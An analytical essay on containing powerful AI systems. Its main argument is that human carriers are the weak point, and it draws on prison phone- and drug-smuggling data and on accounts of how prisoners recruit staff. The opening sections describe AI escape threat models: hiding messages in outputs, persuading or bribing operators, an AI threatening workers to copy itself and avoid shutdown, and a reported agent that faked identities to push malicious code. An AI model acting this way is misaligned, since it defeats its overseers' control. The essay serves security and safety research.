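# Human carriers as the weak point in containing powerful AI systems

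## What containing an AI system means, and why it is compared with a prison

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system from affecting the outside world except through channels its operators permit. Older writing calls this "boxing". *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme for controlling very capable AI, in which boxing is "physical or informational containment" that limits what a system can sense and act on. In its strict form, this would mean a guarded building, computers with no internet connection, and rules about everything that goes in or out. People would still have to enter and leave, and each of them could carry something.

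Operators want to contain the running system, which could use any connection it found to act on other computers or copy itself to them. They also want to contain the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Finally, they want to control the system's messages, meaning any output that a person or machine might act on. Weights and messages escape in different ways. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive but would take a long time to leak through a slow connection. A message can be a single word that a person memorizes and carries out.

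Operators mostly try to keep out connections and devices. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for an AI laboratory that could plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers. Under these rules, protected rooms have radio shielding, no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows. Incoming data waits in a separate staging area while software screens it for hidden attacks, and people review at least a sample of what the software flags.

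The laboratory's network also has an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. Under the official definitions, some data still crosses an air gap, but people control what does. The definition in US government and internet standards, reproduced in an Estonian glossary entry, AKIT's *air gap (2)*, allows data to cross "only manually, under human control". The *logical perimeter* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives "air gap" as the common name for the place where someone with authority reviews a system's output. Air gaps are also far from standard practice for AI. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres, as *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* quotes it, recommends physical air gaps only "sometimes".

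Some of the traffic into and out of a contained system is for maintenance. An isolated computer cannot download its own updates, so administrators have to download them elsewhere and install them by hand, according to TechTarget's *air gapping*. Hardware also needs repair. Research brings in more people, because the purpose of keeping a powerful system is to study it or use it. The isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues describe can extend to remote offices, and somebody has to carry encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the narrow link out of its most protected area. Even a system that only answers questions puts text in front of a human, which an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, counts as a risk in itself.

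Harsher designs also need people. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes special chips and software to contain a malicious AI, with the destruction of the data centre by fire or flood as a last resort. Seven administrators, whom the paper calls "partially trusted", would share the controls. Because the AI may have manipulated some of them, five would have to agree to loosen the isolation, but only three to tighten it. Inspectors would also check for hardware that a technician had added at the AI's prompting.

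Those seven are gatekeepers, people who can release a contained AI or widen its access. A carrier is a person who takes a device, data or a message across a security boundary, knowingly or not, and most carriers have no power to release anything. Both are usually insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to a site or system, including contractors. Some recent writing extends the term to the AI itself. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) proposes that the US government put AI models under the same kind of insider programme as its cleared staff. The older sense, which covers only people, is the useful one for asking who crosses the boundary.

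### From leaking programs to human operators

The idea of containment began with ordinary software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed none of the data to the program's owner. Files and direct messages were the obvious leaks, but a program could also encode data in its bill, or vary its load on the machine to slow other programs in a pattern that an accomplice could read. Lampson called routes like this last one, which were never meant to carry information, covert channels.

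Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical". He proposed instead that anything a confined program calls must be either confined as well or trusted. The supervisor (the operating system, in today's terms) cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

Lampson's note does not discuss staff, and its rule becomes awkward when they take the supervisor's place. An engineer who reads an AI system's output and then goes home is not confined, so the company has to trust the engineer and needs some basis for doing so.

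Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, considered how to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Developers would want to test such a system before relying on it, but the tests that show whether testing is safe might be dangerous too. They found an air gap inadequate because it does not protect the test results or the hardware from tampering, it is burdensome to work with, and developers may add connections to get around a technical problem. The AI might also persuade an operator to release it, as some people playing the AI in text-chat games had persuaded other players to do.

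A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote more about the staff in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They warned that an employee might release an AI for ideological reasons and that a working prototype would attract spies. The AI could also hide messages in the images it produced or in its pattern of power use. The act that frees it, such as plugging something in, might look harmless, especially to a non-expert. They noted, however, that very few people need to deal with such a system directly, so a company can screen and train them carefully, although those few would face "extremely clever trickery".

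The size of that advantage depends on who counts as dealing with the system directly. The weights may well have few custodians, but an air-gapped network with several sites probably has many researchers, technicians and guards. Babcock and colleagues also had only informal role-play as evidence of how people behave at such a boundary, with no record from a real workplace.

### Who carries, and for whom

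It helps to sort carriers by whether they know what they are carrying and whom they act for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives some support for both distinctions. It compares British guidance on insider risk with a case about a company called RobotCorp, whose AI is assumed to be misaligned (to have aims its makers did not intend). The case had left out the AI's possible influence over employees. Harm could come from "witting or unwitting collaboration between AI and humans", or from an outsider's manipulation.

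Carriers who know what they are doing may act on their own behalf, for an outside party, or for the AI. An employee might free an AI out of conviction, an engineer might copy weights for a foreign government, and a worker might smuggle out a file because the AI has offered money or made a threat.

Each of these people has a counterpart who helps without knowing it. A developer may bring in a wireless adapter to finish a job sooner, with no idea what else will use the connection. An administrator may install an update without knowing that an attacker has altered it. A researcher may take home an image in which the AI has hidden a message. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a near-example of an AI trying to use someone this way. In July 2026, an agent with open internet access invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious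 code, but the maintainer refused.

The threat of prosecution cannot deter people who do not realise they are carrying anything. A search can find a drive regardless of what its owner knew, but not a sentence somebody has memorised. People who bring phones to prisoners presumably almost always know it, so evidence from prisons applies mainly to carriers who know they are carrying something.

### The argument from prisons

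That record covers many years of real staff and visitors at a guarded boundary, which is the kind of evidence the containment papers lacked. Prisons have walls, guards, searches and legal penalties for smuggling, but mobile phones still get in. Walls and rules alone therefore do not stop people from carrying things in. In *Keeping Contraband Out of Prisons*, the security writer Schneier (2008) applied the same reasoning to airports. He linked to a story about a death-row inmate with a phone and asked how airports could hope to keep contraband out if prisons could not.

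This conclusion leaves open how often smugglers succeed and whether a better arrangement would stop them. Applying it to AI also requires assuming that a prison is at least as hard to smuggle into as an AI facility would be. One of Schneier's readers doubted something close to this, writing that prisons exist to keep people in. If the aim were to keep things out, the reader argued, guards, administrators and visitors would be strip-searched every time they entered.

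Still, prisons and AI containment facilities both need people to come and go, and both hold someone or something that may want contact with the outside and may offer a reward for it. Both also rely on insiders to enforce the rules, though those insiders are the best placed to break them, and a single willing carrier can be enough to breach either one.

In *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, Chris Said (2023) compared a contained AI with an imprisoned crime boss to answer a common doubt about how software inside a computer could do much damage. He pointed to crime bosses who ran their businesses from prison, above all Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the head of Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. By Said's account, Guzmán kept leading the cartel through surrogates, bribed nearly everyone in the prison so that he could escape, and ordered the murder of a guard who tried to thwart him. Said then imagined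 an AI that manages a company's finances and tries to copy itself to avoid shutdown. It needs a worker's help, gets it with a bribe or a threat, and uses its first few loyalists to recruit more.

Said also thought that the AI industry of 2023 was laxer than Guzmán's Mexican prison. Chatbots could talk to anybody, while Guzmán could talk to only a few outsiders. They had been trained on almost the whole internet, which he could not read. There was only one Guzmán, but anyone could copy a model if the company had published its weights. These differences apply to publicly released products, and strict isolation would remove most of them, but someone inside could still be bribed or threatened.

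One reply is that Guzmán had a great deal of help. His brother Arturo ran the business while he was in prison, and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. If so, the case shows how far a rich outside organisation can corrupt a prison, but it is much weaker evidence that a prisoner could build such an organisation from a cell. Said partly concedes this with the phrase "via surrogates". An isolated AI with no associates or money outside would first have to recruit a helper, and Guzmán's history has little bearing on that step. An AI that already controlled a company's money, as in Said's scenario, would start from a better position.

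Guzmán is also an example of successful containment. Said noted that a maximum-security prison in Colorado was holding him at the time, and took this as a standard for AI companies to meet or exceed. This suggests that the quality of a prison makes a large difference.

Several differences between a prison and an AI facility could weaken the comparison, and some of them could cut either way:

- AI researchers earn many times what a prison officer earns, and fewer of them may need access. The contractors who guard, clean and repair the building may earn no more than the officer does.
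- A phone is an ordinary object that nearly everyone owns, and nobody has to explain having one until they reach the gate. A drive full of model weights is not ordinary at all, though the phone in an AI engineer's pocket is.
- Prisoners have family and friends outside, sometimes a gang, and some have money. A newly trained AI has none of these, although a foreign government that wants the weights could supply the money.
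- A prison may hold hundreds of people, any of whom might pay for a phone. An AI facility may hold one system, or a great many running copies of it.
- Guards can bring in a phone without much danger to themselves. Another of Schneier's readers suggested that this is why bribed guards would supply phones and drugs, which keep prisoners happy, and not hacksaws. It is unclear which of these an AI company's staff would take a forbidden connection to be.
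- One success can do far more harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centres that train leading models. Officers who find a phone can confiscate it, whereas a company that discovers the theft of its weights has no sure way to get every copy back.

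## How phones get into prisons and how they are counted

Staff, visitors, contractors and prisoners returning from court or work bring phones into prisons. Phones also come in by mail, over the fence and by drone. Prison officials can describe these routes fairly well, but it is much harder to say how many phones come in by each one, or how many phones prisoners have at any given time.

The British government study *The demand for and use of illicit phones in prison* (Ellison, Coates and colleagues, 2018) is especially useful on how phones get into prisons because it includes prisoners' own accounts. The researchers surveyed the prisons of England and Wales in 2014 and got replies from 80 of 119. They also interviewed 20 heads of security and 67 prisoners.

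### The routes in

Prison staff enter with permission every working day, so an employee who smuggles phones needs a buyer and a way past any search at the staff entrance. Prisoners told Ellison and colleagues that corrupt staff included delivery and training workers as well as uniformed officers, and that less experienced staff were the most likely to be targeted. Dealers relied on staff more than did prisoners who wanted one phone for themselves. Peterson, Kim and Shukla (2024), in *Contraband and Interdiction Modalities Used in Correctional Facilities*, cite earlier reports of US staff earning hundreds of dollars per phone.

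A visitor also comes in through the gate, but has to pass the phone to the prisoner while officers watch, and the prisoner then has to get it back to a cell. The British prisoners thought this risky. Some did not want to ask their families to take the chance, or to risk having all later visits held under closed conditions.

Contractors and volunteers are also allowed in, and some bring tools or supplies that could hide a phone. They still have to find a prisoner to give it to, which is presumably harder for someone who comes once to repair a boiler than for a teacher who comes every week.

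Prisoners can bring in their own phones. Ellison and colleagues report that people who expected a prison sentence would hide a miniature phone inside their bodies before they went to court. This requires planning but no accomplice. A pat search will not find the phone, and a metal detector may miss it because the smallest phones contain little metal. Others hid phones in their belongings when they moved between prisons. Prisoners in high-security prisons said it was difficult to get a phone through the entry process and even harder to keep it hidden afterwards.

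Someone who smuggles a phone in by mail needs only an address and good packaging, and never has to face an officer. But mail room staff opened and searched all social mail in 97% of the US prisons that Peterson and colleagues surveyed. A phone is also bulky for a letter, though a SIM card is not.

Throwing a package over the fence avoids the searches at the gate. The thrower needs a spot within range and a prisoner who can reach where it lands. Peterson and colleagues learned that some Florida prisons were exposed because they had large open yards, nearby public roads and trees for cover. In Britain, prisoners said that throwovers worked best in cities or where they had local connections. One package could hold several phones, and dealers accepted losing some packages to officers as part of the business.

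A drone pilot can deliver phones without standing near the fence, but needs a drop point or a window that a prisoner can reach through, and has to avoid netting and being seen. Drones were not yet a route for phones when Ellison and colleagues did their research, but they were a major one a decade later. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025-26* describes gangs in England and Wales using drones to deliver large packages of drugs, steroids and phones to prisons with damaged netting and easily breached windows.

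Smugglers in the United States increasingly deliver phones to prisons by drone, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Promoting Technological Solutions to Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2025). ABC News' *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026) covers an alleged operation that supplied ten federal prisons. WSB-TV's *Massive prison smuggling operation using drones, some looked like ‘small airport’* (2026) reports that the crew stored goods and loaded drones at a former daycare centre they called "the lab". Prosecutors described the arrests as the largest of their kind in US history. Two months later, officers in Virginia seized goods worth $324,000, including 17 phones, after a single attempted delivery, according to WFMD's *Attempted drone incursion at Virginia prison* (2026).

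Throwovers and drones get phones past a prison's boundary without help from staff, and prisoners can pick them up. A contained AI cannot pick anything up, so at an AI facility both routes would need an employee to bring the package indoors. A count of all the phones found in prisons includes those that arrived by throwover or drone, so it overstates how many staff bring in.

### What two American surveys found

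Shukla, Peterson and Kim (2024) asked the prison departments of all 50 US states about phones found in 2020. They received 31 replies, 20 of which they could use. Those 20 states held more than 55% of the country's state prisoners, though few of the states were in the West. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, published the results as *The Scope, Severity, and Interdiction of Contraband Cell Phones in Correctional Facilities*.

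The 20 departments recovered 25,840 phones, an average of 1,292 each, though hardly any department was near that average. Half recovered 180 or fewer, and the lowest total was 14. The highest was 7,971, and a second department also passed 6,000, so those two recovered more than half of all the phones.

The researchers then asked departments how serious a problem each route was. Close to 35% called throwovers a serious problem, while 25% said the same of security staff and 25% of non-security staff. More than half said prisoners returning from court or work were a minor problem or no problem. Visitors, contractors and volunteers ranked lowest.

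The same three researchers had run an earlier survey, the National Survey of Correctional Contraband, with quite different results. It covered 301 prisons in Arkansas, Florida, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas and Wyoming, about a fifth of all US state prisons, and asked about 2018. Respondents rated the routes as follows:

| Route | Not a problem | Somewhat of a problem | A big problem |
|---|---|---|---|
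| Visitors | 12.3% | 49.8% | 37.9% |
| Thrown or flown over the perimeter | 49.7% | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Prisoners returning to the prison | 44.5% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| Letters and packages | 21.6% | 56.2% | 22.3% |
| Non-security staff | 34.1% | 57.9% | 8.0% |
| Security staff | 28.4% | 65.2% | 6.4% |
| Volunteers | 73.7% | 23.9% | 2.4% |
| Contractors | 77.8% | 21.5% | 0.7% |

Visitors rank first in the 2018 survey but near the bottom in the 2020 survey, probably partly because the 2018 question covered all contraband, including drugs, which are easier than phones to pass across a table or put in an envelope. Many prisons also banned visits for much of 2020. Individual prisons answered for 2018, while state departments answered for 2020, and a department with one badly affected prison might well call throwovers a serious problem for the whole state.

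Only 6.4% of prisons rated smuggling by security staff a big problem, but another 65.2% rated it somewhat of a problem. By that measure, it is common but seldom a prison's worst problem. Throwovers and drones varied much more between prisons. Half had no problem with them and a quarter had a big one, which fits what the researchers heard in Florida about roads and trees.

### Who names the routes

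These ratings are the opinions of prison managers, who answer for the conduct of their staff. Blaming officers invites questions about hiring and supervision, whereas blaming outsiders who throw packages over the fence helps managers ask for money for nets and cameras. Even so, managers in more than 70% of the 301 prisons named security staff as at least somewhat of a problem. Because they had reason to understate the problem, their answers are some evidence that staff are involved, and the true figure could be higher.

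In Britain, heads of security most often said that phones were thrown over the wall or brought in by arriving prisoners. Prisoners agreed that these routes mattered but also named corrupt staff and visits. Prisoners' interests might have shaped their answers too. A prisoner might want to protect a route that still works or keep suspicion off his family, and might not mind getting an officer into trouble. The heads of security also chose which prisoners the researchers met.

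Even an honest manager can identify some smuggling routes more easily than others. A package in the yard is obviously a throwover, but a phone under a mattress could have come in by any route. In the British survey, a third of the prisons that answered could link no more than a quarter of the phones they found to a particular prisoner. If they often could not tell whose phone it was, they probably could not tell who had brought it in. This would make throwovers seem more common than they are, and smuggling by staff less common.

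### Why finds do not measure phones

A recovery is a phone that officers have found and seized. The number of recoveries depends on how many phones there are and what share of them officers find. If 1,000 phones pass through a prison in a year and officers find 20% of them, they record 200 recoveries. If another prison has 500 phones and officers find 40%, they also record 200. Nobody could tell from these totals that the second prison has half as many phones. If officers in the first prison also started finding 40%, their count would double to 400 even if no more phones came in.

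A prison can't work out what share of contraband phones it has found without knowing how many it has missed. Ellison and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found no study that estimated how many prisoners in a given population had a phone.

Replacement also complicates the count. If officers seize all 50 phones in a wing every three months and prisoners replace them each time, officers will record 200 recoveries in a year, even though the wing never held more than 50 phones at once.

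In a statistical model by Peterson and colleagues, each additional kind of countermeasure that a prison used was associated with about 29% more phone recoveries. The researchers suggest that prisons with more contraband adopted more countermeasures. They also point out that the number of recoveries depends on a prison's efforts to find contraband as well as on how much contraband it has.

The units also vary. The 2018 survey defined a recovery as an incident in which staff found something, and one incident can involve several phones. The prison and probation service of England and Wales (HMPPS, 2026) reports both incidents and phones. In the year to March 2026, its staff recorded 11,916 incidents (down 2% on the year before) involving 15,375 phones (down 3%). They also found 7,322 SIM cards. HMPPS warns that a rise in finds may only mean that staff are detecting more of what is there, and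 the same caution must apply to a fall. Comparisons between figures from before and after March 2022 are even less reliable, because prisons changed how they record finds that month.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Rates that HMPPS gives for other incidents imply a population of about 87,000 prisoners, or roughly 136 phone incidents per 1,000 prisoners. The six American states had about 31 per 1,000 in 2018. British prisoners may have several times as many phones, or British officers may look harder for them. Much also happened in the seven years between the two figures.

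The 2020 count may be the best available for the United States as a whole. The FCC was still citing it in September 2025, when it proposed to let state and local prisons jam phone signals. It has since approved this, according to *FCC Approves Cellphone Jamming in State and Local Prisons* (Bosch, 2026). Some states publish newer totals. California recovered 900 phones in 2007, 10,700 in 2010 and 6,776 in 2022, but we can't tell how the number of phones in its prisons changed over that period without separate evidence on searching.

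Drone figures need even more care. HMPPS recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, down 13% from 1,712. Under the rules in the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), a sighting counts only if staff saw the drone themselves, several drones seen together count as one incident, and a drone that delivers nothing still counts. A night flight that nobody notices is not counted. Even if incidents did fall, the amount delivered could have grown, because HM Inspectorate of Prisons found that packages had become larger.

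An AI company would have the same problem with its own records. If its guards found no forbidden devices last year, either nobody brought any in or the guards missed them. The company could not tell which without testing the guards, for instance by sending people through with hidden drives.

### What prisoners want phones for, and what they pay

Heads of security and prisoners disagree about why prisoners want phones. In the British survey, 89% of the prisons that answered agreed that prisoners used phones to deal drugs inside, and 81% agreed that they used them to keep in touch with family and friends. In interviews, most heads of security insisted that crime and profit were the main reasons. Prisoners accepted that dealers depended on phones, but said the more important reason was to talk to partners and children.

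Ellison and colleagues also examined the contents of 732 seized phones and SIM cards, of which 282 held messages. Of these, 154 had supportive messages to or from family and friends, 27 had controlling or threatening remarks, and nine had some discussion of drugs. This favours the prisoners' account, but less strongly than it first appears, because many messages were too short or too full of slang to classify, and prisoners who deal drugs have more reason to delete their messages than those who write to family.

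Call records from Mississippi suggest the same. *A Case Study of Mississippi State Penitentiary’s Managed Access Technology* (Grommon, Carter and colleagues, 2015) analysed five months of calls blocked by a managed access system, a private cell network that intercepts calls from every phone in a prison and connects only those from phones on an approved list. Call attempts rose on Mother's Day and public holidays. One of the most frequently dialled numbers was a library line that plays stories for children. The researchers could not tell from the data how many calls concerned crime, and some of the blocked phones may not have belonged to prisoners.

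High prices reflect the strong demand for phones in prison. One British prison reported that a phone sold for £150 to £500 depending on the model, or rented for £15 to £50 a night. An owner who rented out a £500 phone at £50 a night would recover its price in ten nights. Other prisons reported prices of up to £1,000. Smartphones were losing value because they were harder to hide than small, basic phones.

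Prisoners want illegal phones partly because of problems with the legal ones. In 2014, most British prisoners had to queue for a shared phone on the landing, with a ten-minute limit and no privacy. The prisoners in the study spent between half and three-quarters of their available money on calls. An illegal phone was often free for the prisoner to use because relatives outside paid the bill.

Two privately run prisons in the study had put monitored phones in cells, one throughout and the other only on a wing for prisoners who had earned extra privileges. In both, staff and prisoners reported fewer illegal phones. The privileged wing is weak evidence because its residents were the best behaved and had the most to lose. The prison with phones in every cell is more informative because prisoners there also said that illegal phones were cheaper than elsewhere. If better searching had made phones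 scarce, their price should have risen, so the lower price suggests that fewer people wanted one. But this evidence comes from people's recollections of one prison, with no count of illegal phones before and after the monitored phones were installed.

Even when prisoners could use legal phones, some kept a mobile because calls on it cost less, and dealers kept theirs because officers could listen to the legal line. Similarly, giving AI staff a quick, approved way to move files may remove an honest engineer's reason to carry a drive, but a thief would still have a reason to carry one.

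Some also claim that cheaper legal calls have reduced smuggling in the United States. The ICS Advocates, who were seeking lower charges for prisoners' calls, referred the FCC to studies that linked recent price cuts to fewer confiscated phones. But they had an interest in that conclusion, and confiscations would also fall if prison officers searched less.

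## Prison staff as smugglers

When the coronavirus reached the United States in early 2020, many prisons stopped visits while their officers kept coming to work. If visitors had been bringing in most of the contraband, much less of it should have turned up after visits stopped. Reporters tested this in Texas and Florida, and researchers tested it in Oregon. They all looked at drugs rather than phones, and their results seem to conflict.

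### The visit bans of 2020

In early March 2020, the Texas prison department banned all mail except plain white paper and a few photographs, because a thick greeting card or a painting can disguise paper soaked in drugs. Two weeks later it stopped visits. Officers found drugs in common areas 2,301 times in 2019 and 2,297 times in 2020, according to *Texas prisons stopped in-person visits and limited mail. Drugs got in anyway*, an investigation by The Texas Tribune and The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice. The number of prisoners fell by about 16%, so finds per prisoner went up. The department also disciplined 1,960 prisoners over drugs in 2020, 18% more than in 2019.

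John Whitmire, who led the state senate's criminal justice committee, said this showed "once and for all" that families were not bringing in the drugs. The figures can't show that, because the 2020 total includes more than two months of normal visits, and because drug finds, like phone recoveries, can hold steady while supply falls if officers find a larger share. The department also said that fewer prisoners were testing positive in random drug tests, as one would expect if supply had fallen.

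Smuggling also became easier for staff. Before the pandemic, officers at one Gulf Coast prison took off their shoes, walked through a metal detector and let a colleague pat them down. In 2020, officers in Texas largely stopped searching one another, partly for fear of infection and partly because they were short-staffed. Texas had closed two smuggling routes while relaxing its checks on a third, and nobody knows how much staff would have brought in under the old checks. More than a dozen people who had lived or worked in the prisons that year told the reporters that low-paid employees were the main source. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tightened its rules for visitors while busy engineers let one another in unchecked.

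The Texas investigation contains little about phones. In late January 2021, ten months after visits stopped, officials locked down the Stiles Unit, a prison in Beaumont, and found 74 phones, along with drugs and jars of alcohol. The department forced out 15 employees, 12 of them guards. Prosecutors had charged nobody when the Texas Tribune published its findings, because many of the items were in common areas and could have been anyone's. Some of the phones may also have been there since before visits stopped.

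From March to September 2020, Florida barred everyone except staff and prisoners' lawyers from entering its prisons. The Miami Herald's *How a ban on visitors impacted the smuggling of drugs into Florida* compares the weight of drugs seized in 2020 with the two years before. The first two rows below come from its analysis, and the third is the difference between them.

| Grams seized per 10,000 prisoners | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
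|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 4,700 | about 4,900 | 6,900 |
| March to September (no visitors in 2020) | 2,900 | 2,700 | 3,100 |
| Rest of the year | 1,800 | about 2,200 | 3,800 |

Over the whole year, officers seized over 40% more drugs by weight than in 2018 or 2019. But if the Herald counted the same drugs in both periods, about four-fifths of the increase on 2019 came in months when prisons allowed visitors. During the ban, the weight was only 15% higher than in the same months of 2019 and 7% higher than in 2018. Pill seizures are better evidence of a rise during the ban. Officers seized about 1,000 pills per 10,000 prisoners, compared with 580 in the same months of 2019.

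Weight is a rough measure. The state's total for 2020 was about 60 kilograms, so a few large packages could change it noticeably, and a gram of marijuana counted as much as a gram of methamphetamine. The prison department said that during the ban, drug incidents went down inside the secure perimeter and up outside it, where officers intercept things like mail. That could mean fewer drugs were reaching prisoners, but the department did not say how much its officers had seized in each place. Florida's figures make it unlikely that visitors were supplying most of the drugs, but they can't show whether the rest came with staff, by mail or over the fence.

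The Oregon study used better measures, and the state closed more routes into its prisons. Oregon kept out visitors, teachers, counsellors and other non-security staff, and stopped work release and many transfers between prisons. Security staff and mail still came in, and people could still throw things over the fence. In *Systemic effects of COVID-19 policy changes on drug availability in prison*, Labrecque, Nobles and Kempany (2025) analysed drug tests and misconduct reports from before and after these changes. They used an interrupted time series, meaning they measured the level and trend before the changes and checked whether later months departed from them.

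The data covered 14 prisons with about 15,000 prisoners from July 2019 to December 2020, according to *Understanding Drug Supply in Prison*, a summary by RTI International, a research institute that took part in the study. Before the changes, about 3% of random urine tests and 9% of tests on prisoners suspected by staff were positive. Both rates dropped significantly, and reports of drug misconduct fell by an average of 72 a month. The declines were most consistent in the six largest prisons, but some drugs still got into every prison.

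A random test does not depend on where officers choose to search, so it is a better guide to supply than the number of finds. But Oregon ran only about 180 random tests a month, and 3% of that is five or six positive results. Eighteen months is also a short time to separate the effect of the ban from seasonal changes. Prisoners also could not move around as much, so a dealer with drugs in one wing may have had trouble selling them in another.

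Oregon kept out many of its own staff as well as visitors, so its visit ban doesn't compare smuggling by families with smuggling by staff, as some people have taken such bans to do. The teachers and counsellors who stayed at home may have been bringing in some of the drugs, and the study can't separate their share from the visitors'. Drug use fell even though security officers kept coming in, which suggests that they were not the only important source.

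The results from Texas and Oregon may conflict less than they seem to. Texas also reported fewer positive random tests, and only its finds and disciplinary cases did not fall. In all three states, drugs thrown over the fence may also have been a larger source in 2020 than before. A prisoner in Georgia told Filter's *The Great Meltdown* that early in the pandemic there were so few officers that "kids could just run to the fence" and throw drugs over. If throwovers replaced some of what visitors had carried, steady finds would not mean that staff had been the main source all along.

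Visitors and mail are probably less important routes for phones than for drugs, because phones are harder to hand over or post. Phones are therefore more likely to come in with staff, over the fence or with the prisoners themselves, though none of the three studies tested this.

### Who gets punished

We can also estimate the staff share from whom prisons catch. Shukla and colleagues' survey covered phones in 20 state prison departments in 2020. It also asked how many people each department had punished over the phones. Between 11 and 15 departments answered each question about punishment.

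| Punished over contraband phones, per department | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff sanctioned | 140 | 3 | 1,407 |
| Security staff dismissed | 30 | 1 | 403 |
| Security staff charged or arrested | 14 | 1 | 65 |
| Non-security staff sanctioned | 18 | 1 | 238 |
| Non-security staff charged or arrested | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Visitors charged or arrested | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Other members of the public charged or arrested | 22 | 0 | 270 |

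The mean of 140 is far above the median of 3 because a few departments account for nearly all the sanctions, so the mean doesn't represent a typical state. Fifteen departments answered that question, which implies a total of about 2,100 sanctioned officers. One department sanctioned 1,407 of them, or two-thirds, while at least eight departments sanctioned three or fewer each. Dismissals were even more concentrated, with one department responsible for about nine in ten.

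The median may also understate smuggling, since a department that sanctions three officers in a year may have three smugglers, or it may have a hundred and rarely investigate. The highest count, 1,407 sanctions, could reflect a very corrupt workforce or a strict rule that catches officers who forget to leave their own phones in the car. There were about five times as many sanctions as dismissals and about ten times as many as arrests, which suggests that most of these officers were not selling phones to prisoners, or that departments could seldom prove it.

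The arrests of outsiders are lopsided too. One department made or reported 270 of roughly 286, leaving about 16 among the other 12. Arrests of officers were spread more evenly, with no department accounting for more than a third of the total. This evidence suggests that most departments catch more officers than outsiders, but officers may simply be easier to catch, because they come back to the same gate every day, while someone who throws a package over a fence at night can be miles away before anyone finds it.

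Whom investigators catch also depends on what they look for. Florida's prison inspectors made 122 arrests for smuggling between 2019 and mid-2022, and the Miami Herald found that four-fifths of those arrested were staff and the rest visitors. The count leaves out visitors whom outside police arrested, and investigating staff is a large part of an inspector's job. In Georgia, a large investigation into drones led to the arrest of 150 people, only eight of them (about 5%) prison employees, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Although that investigation targeted drones, its phone taps also exposed a separate scheme that relied on prison employees.

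Before the pandemic, Florida officials could consistently attribute only about 2.5% of prison contraband directly to visitors, according to the Florida Justice Institute's *Florida prisons see visitation upheaval as corrections officials cite contraband crisis*. Mail accounted for less than 2% of the items that the state intercepted on their way in between January 2019 and April 2021. These figures cover only what officers found and could trace, so they don't prove that everything else came through staff or over the fence. But they make it hard to defend a policy that focuses mostly on visits and letters.

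This evidence suggests that staff bring in a substantial share of contraband in some prison systems and that their share varies a great deal from one prison to another, but it doesn't support a reliable percentage.

### How prisoners recruit officers

The simplest way for a prisoner to recruit a staff member is to offer money. One Texas prisoner described the usual opening as "are you interested in making a little extra money?" Other prisoners take longer and start with something that hardly looks like corruption.

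Prisoners see the same staff for long shifts, week after week, so they can notice who is exhausted, lonely or short of money and choose whom to ask for help. The Miami Herald reported that gang members look for employees who are open to temptation or blackmail. Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen (2010) interviewed 32 prisoners involved in improper relationships with staff and described such prisoners as adept at manipulating officers.

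Small favours come next. An officer accepts a gift, shares some food or talks about her children. *Professional Boundaries in Corrections* explains that exchanging gifts brings contraband into the prison, and that a prisoner could use personal details to threaten the officer's family. The favour may also break a rule, which gives the prisoner something to report.

Favours can grow into friendship or romance, which can bring a feeling of obligation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hundreds of GA prison employees had a lucrative side hustle* (2023) describes a 22-year-old officer at Georgia's Baldwin State Prison, a single mother and former shop worker. She brought a prisoner a small amount of marijuana for his birthday, and the article mentions no payment. She told an investigator that he had helped her at a low point and that she regretted "falling for him". The department fired her after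 nine months in the job.

Phones already inside make this stage easier, because the prisoner can keep in touch when the officer is off duty. A smuggled phone can therefore help a prisoner arrange the next delivery. In South Carolina, the prison department said that an officer had a romance with a prisoner who used a contraband phone, and that she failed to report it, according to Corrections1. In another Georgia case, a seized phone showed 155 contacts between a gang member and a lieutenant.

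Staff may then be paid, either as a reward or as a way out of debt. The lieutenant, who had worked in prisons since 1999, admitted carrying in drug-soaked papers three times, folded in his pocket like ordinary paperwork, for $2,500 each time. He had fallen behind on his mortgage and car payments despite a $52,000 salary and a second job as a hospital guard.

Once an officer has smuggled contraband, stopping is dangerous because the prisoner and his friends know about the crime. Some officers also have reason to fear violence. Georgia prosecutors accuse Nathan Weekes, a prisoner at Smith State Prison, of ordering the murder of an officer who, investigators believe, was cracking down on contraband. The killers went to the wrong house and shot an 88-year-old man. Prosecutors also accuse Weekes of ordering the murder of a former officer who had been implicated in the contraband scheme.

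There is better evidence that officers smuggle for affection or payment than that they do so under threat. Officers who talk to investigators mostly mention money or a relationship. A frightened officer may say nothing, and one who has been caught has a good reason to claim that somebody forced her. Confessions are not always reliable about money or relationships either. An officer at Hancock State Prison, caught with drugs in water bottles, said it was her first attempt, for a promised $3,000. Her phone showed 35 payments, worth more than $5,000, involving friends and relatives of prisoners in eight prisons.

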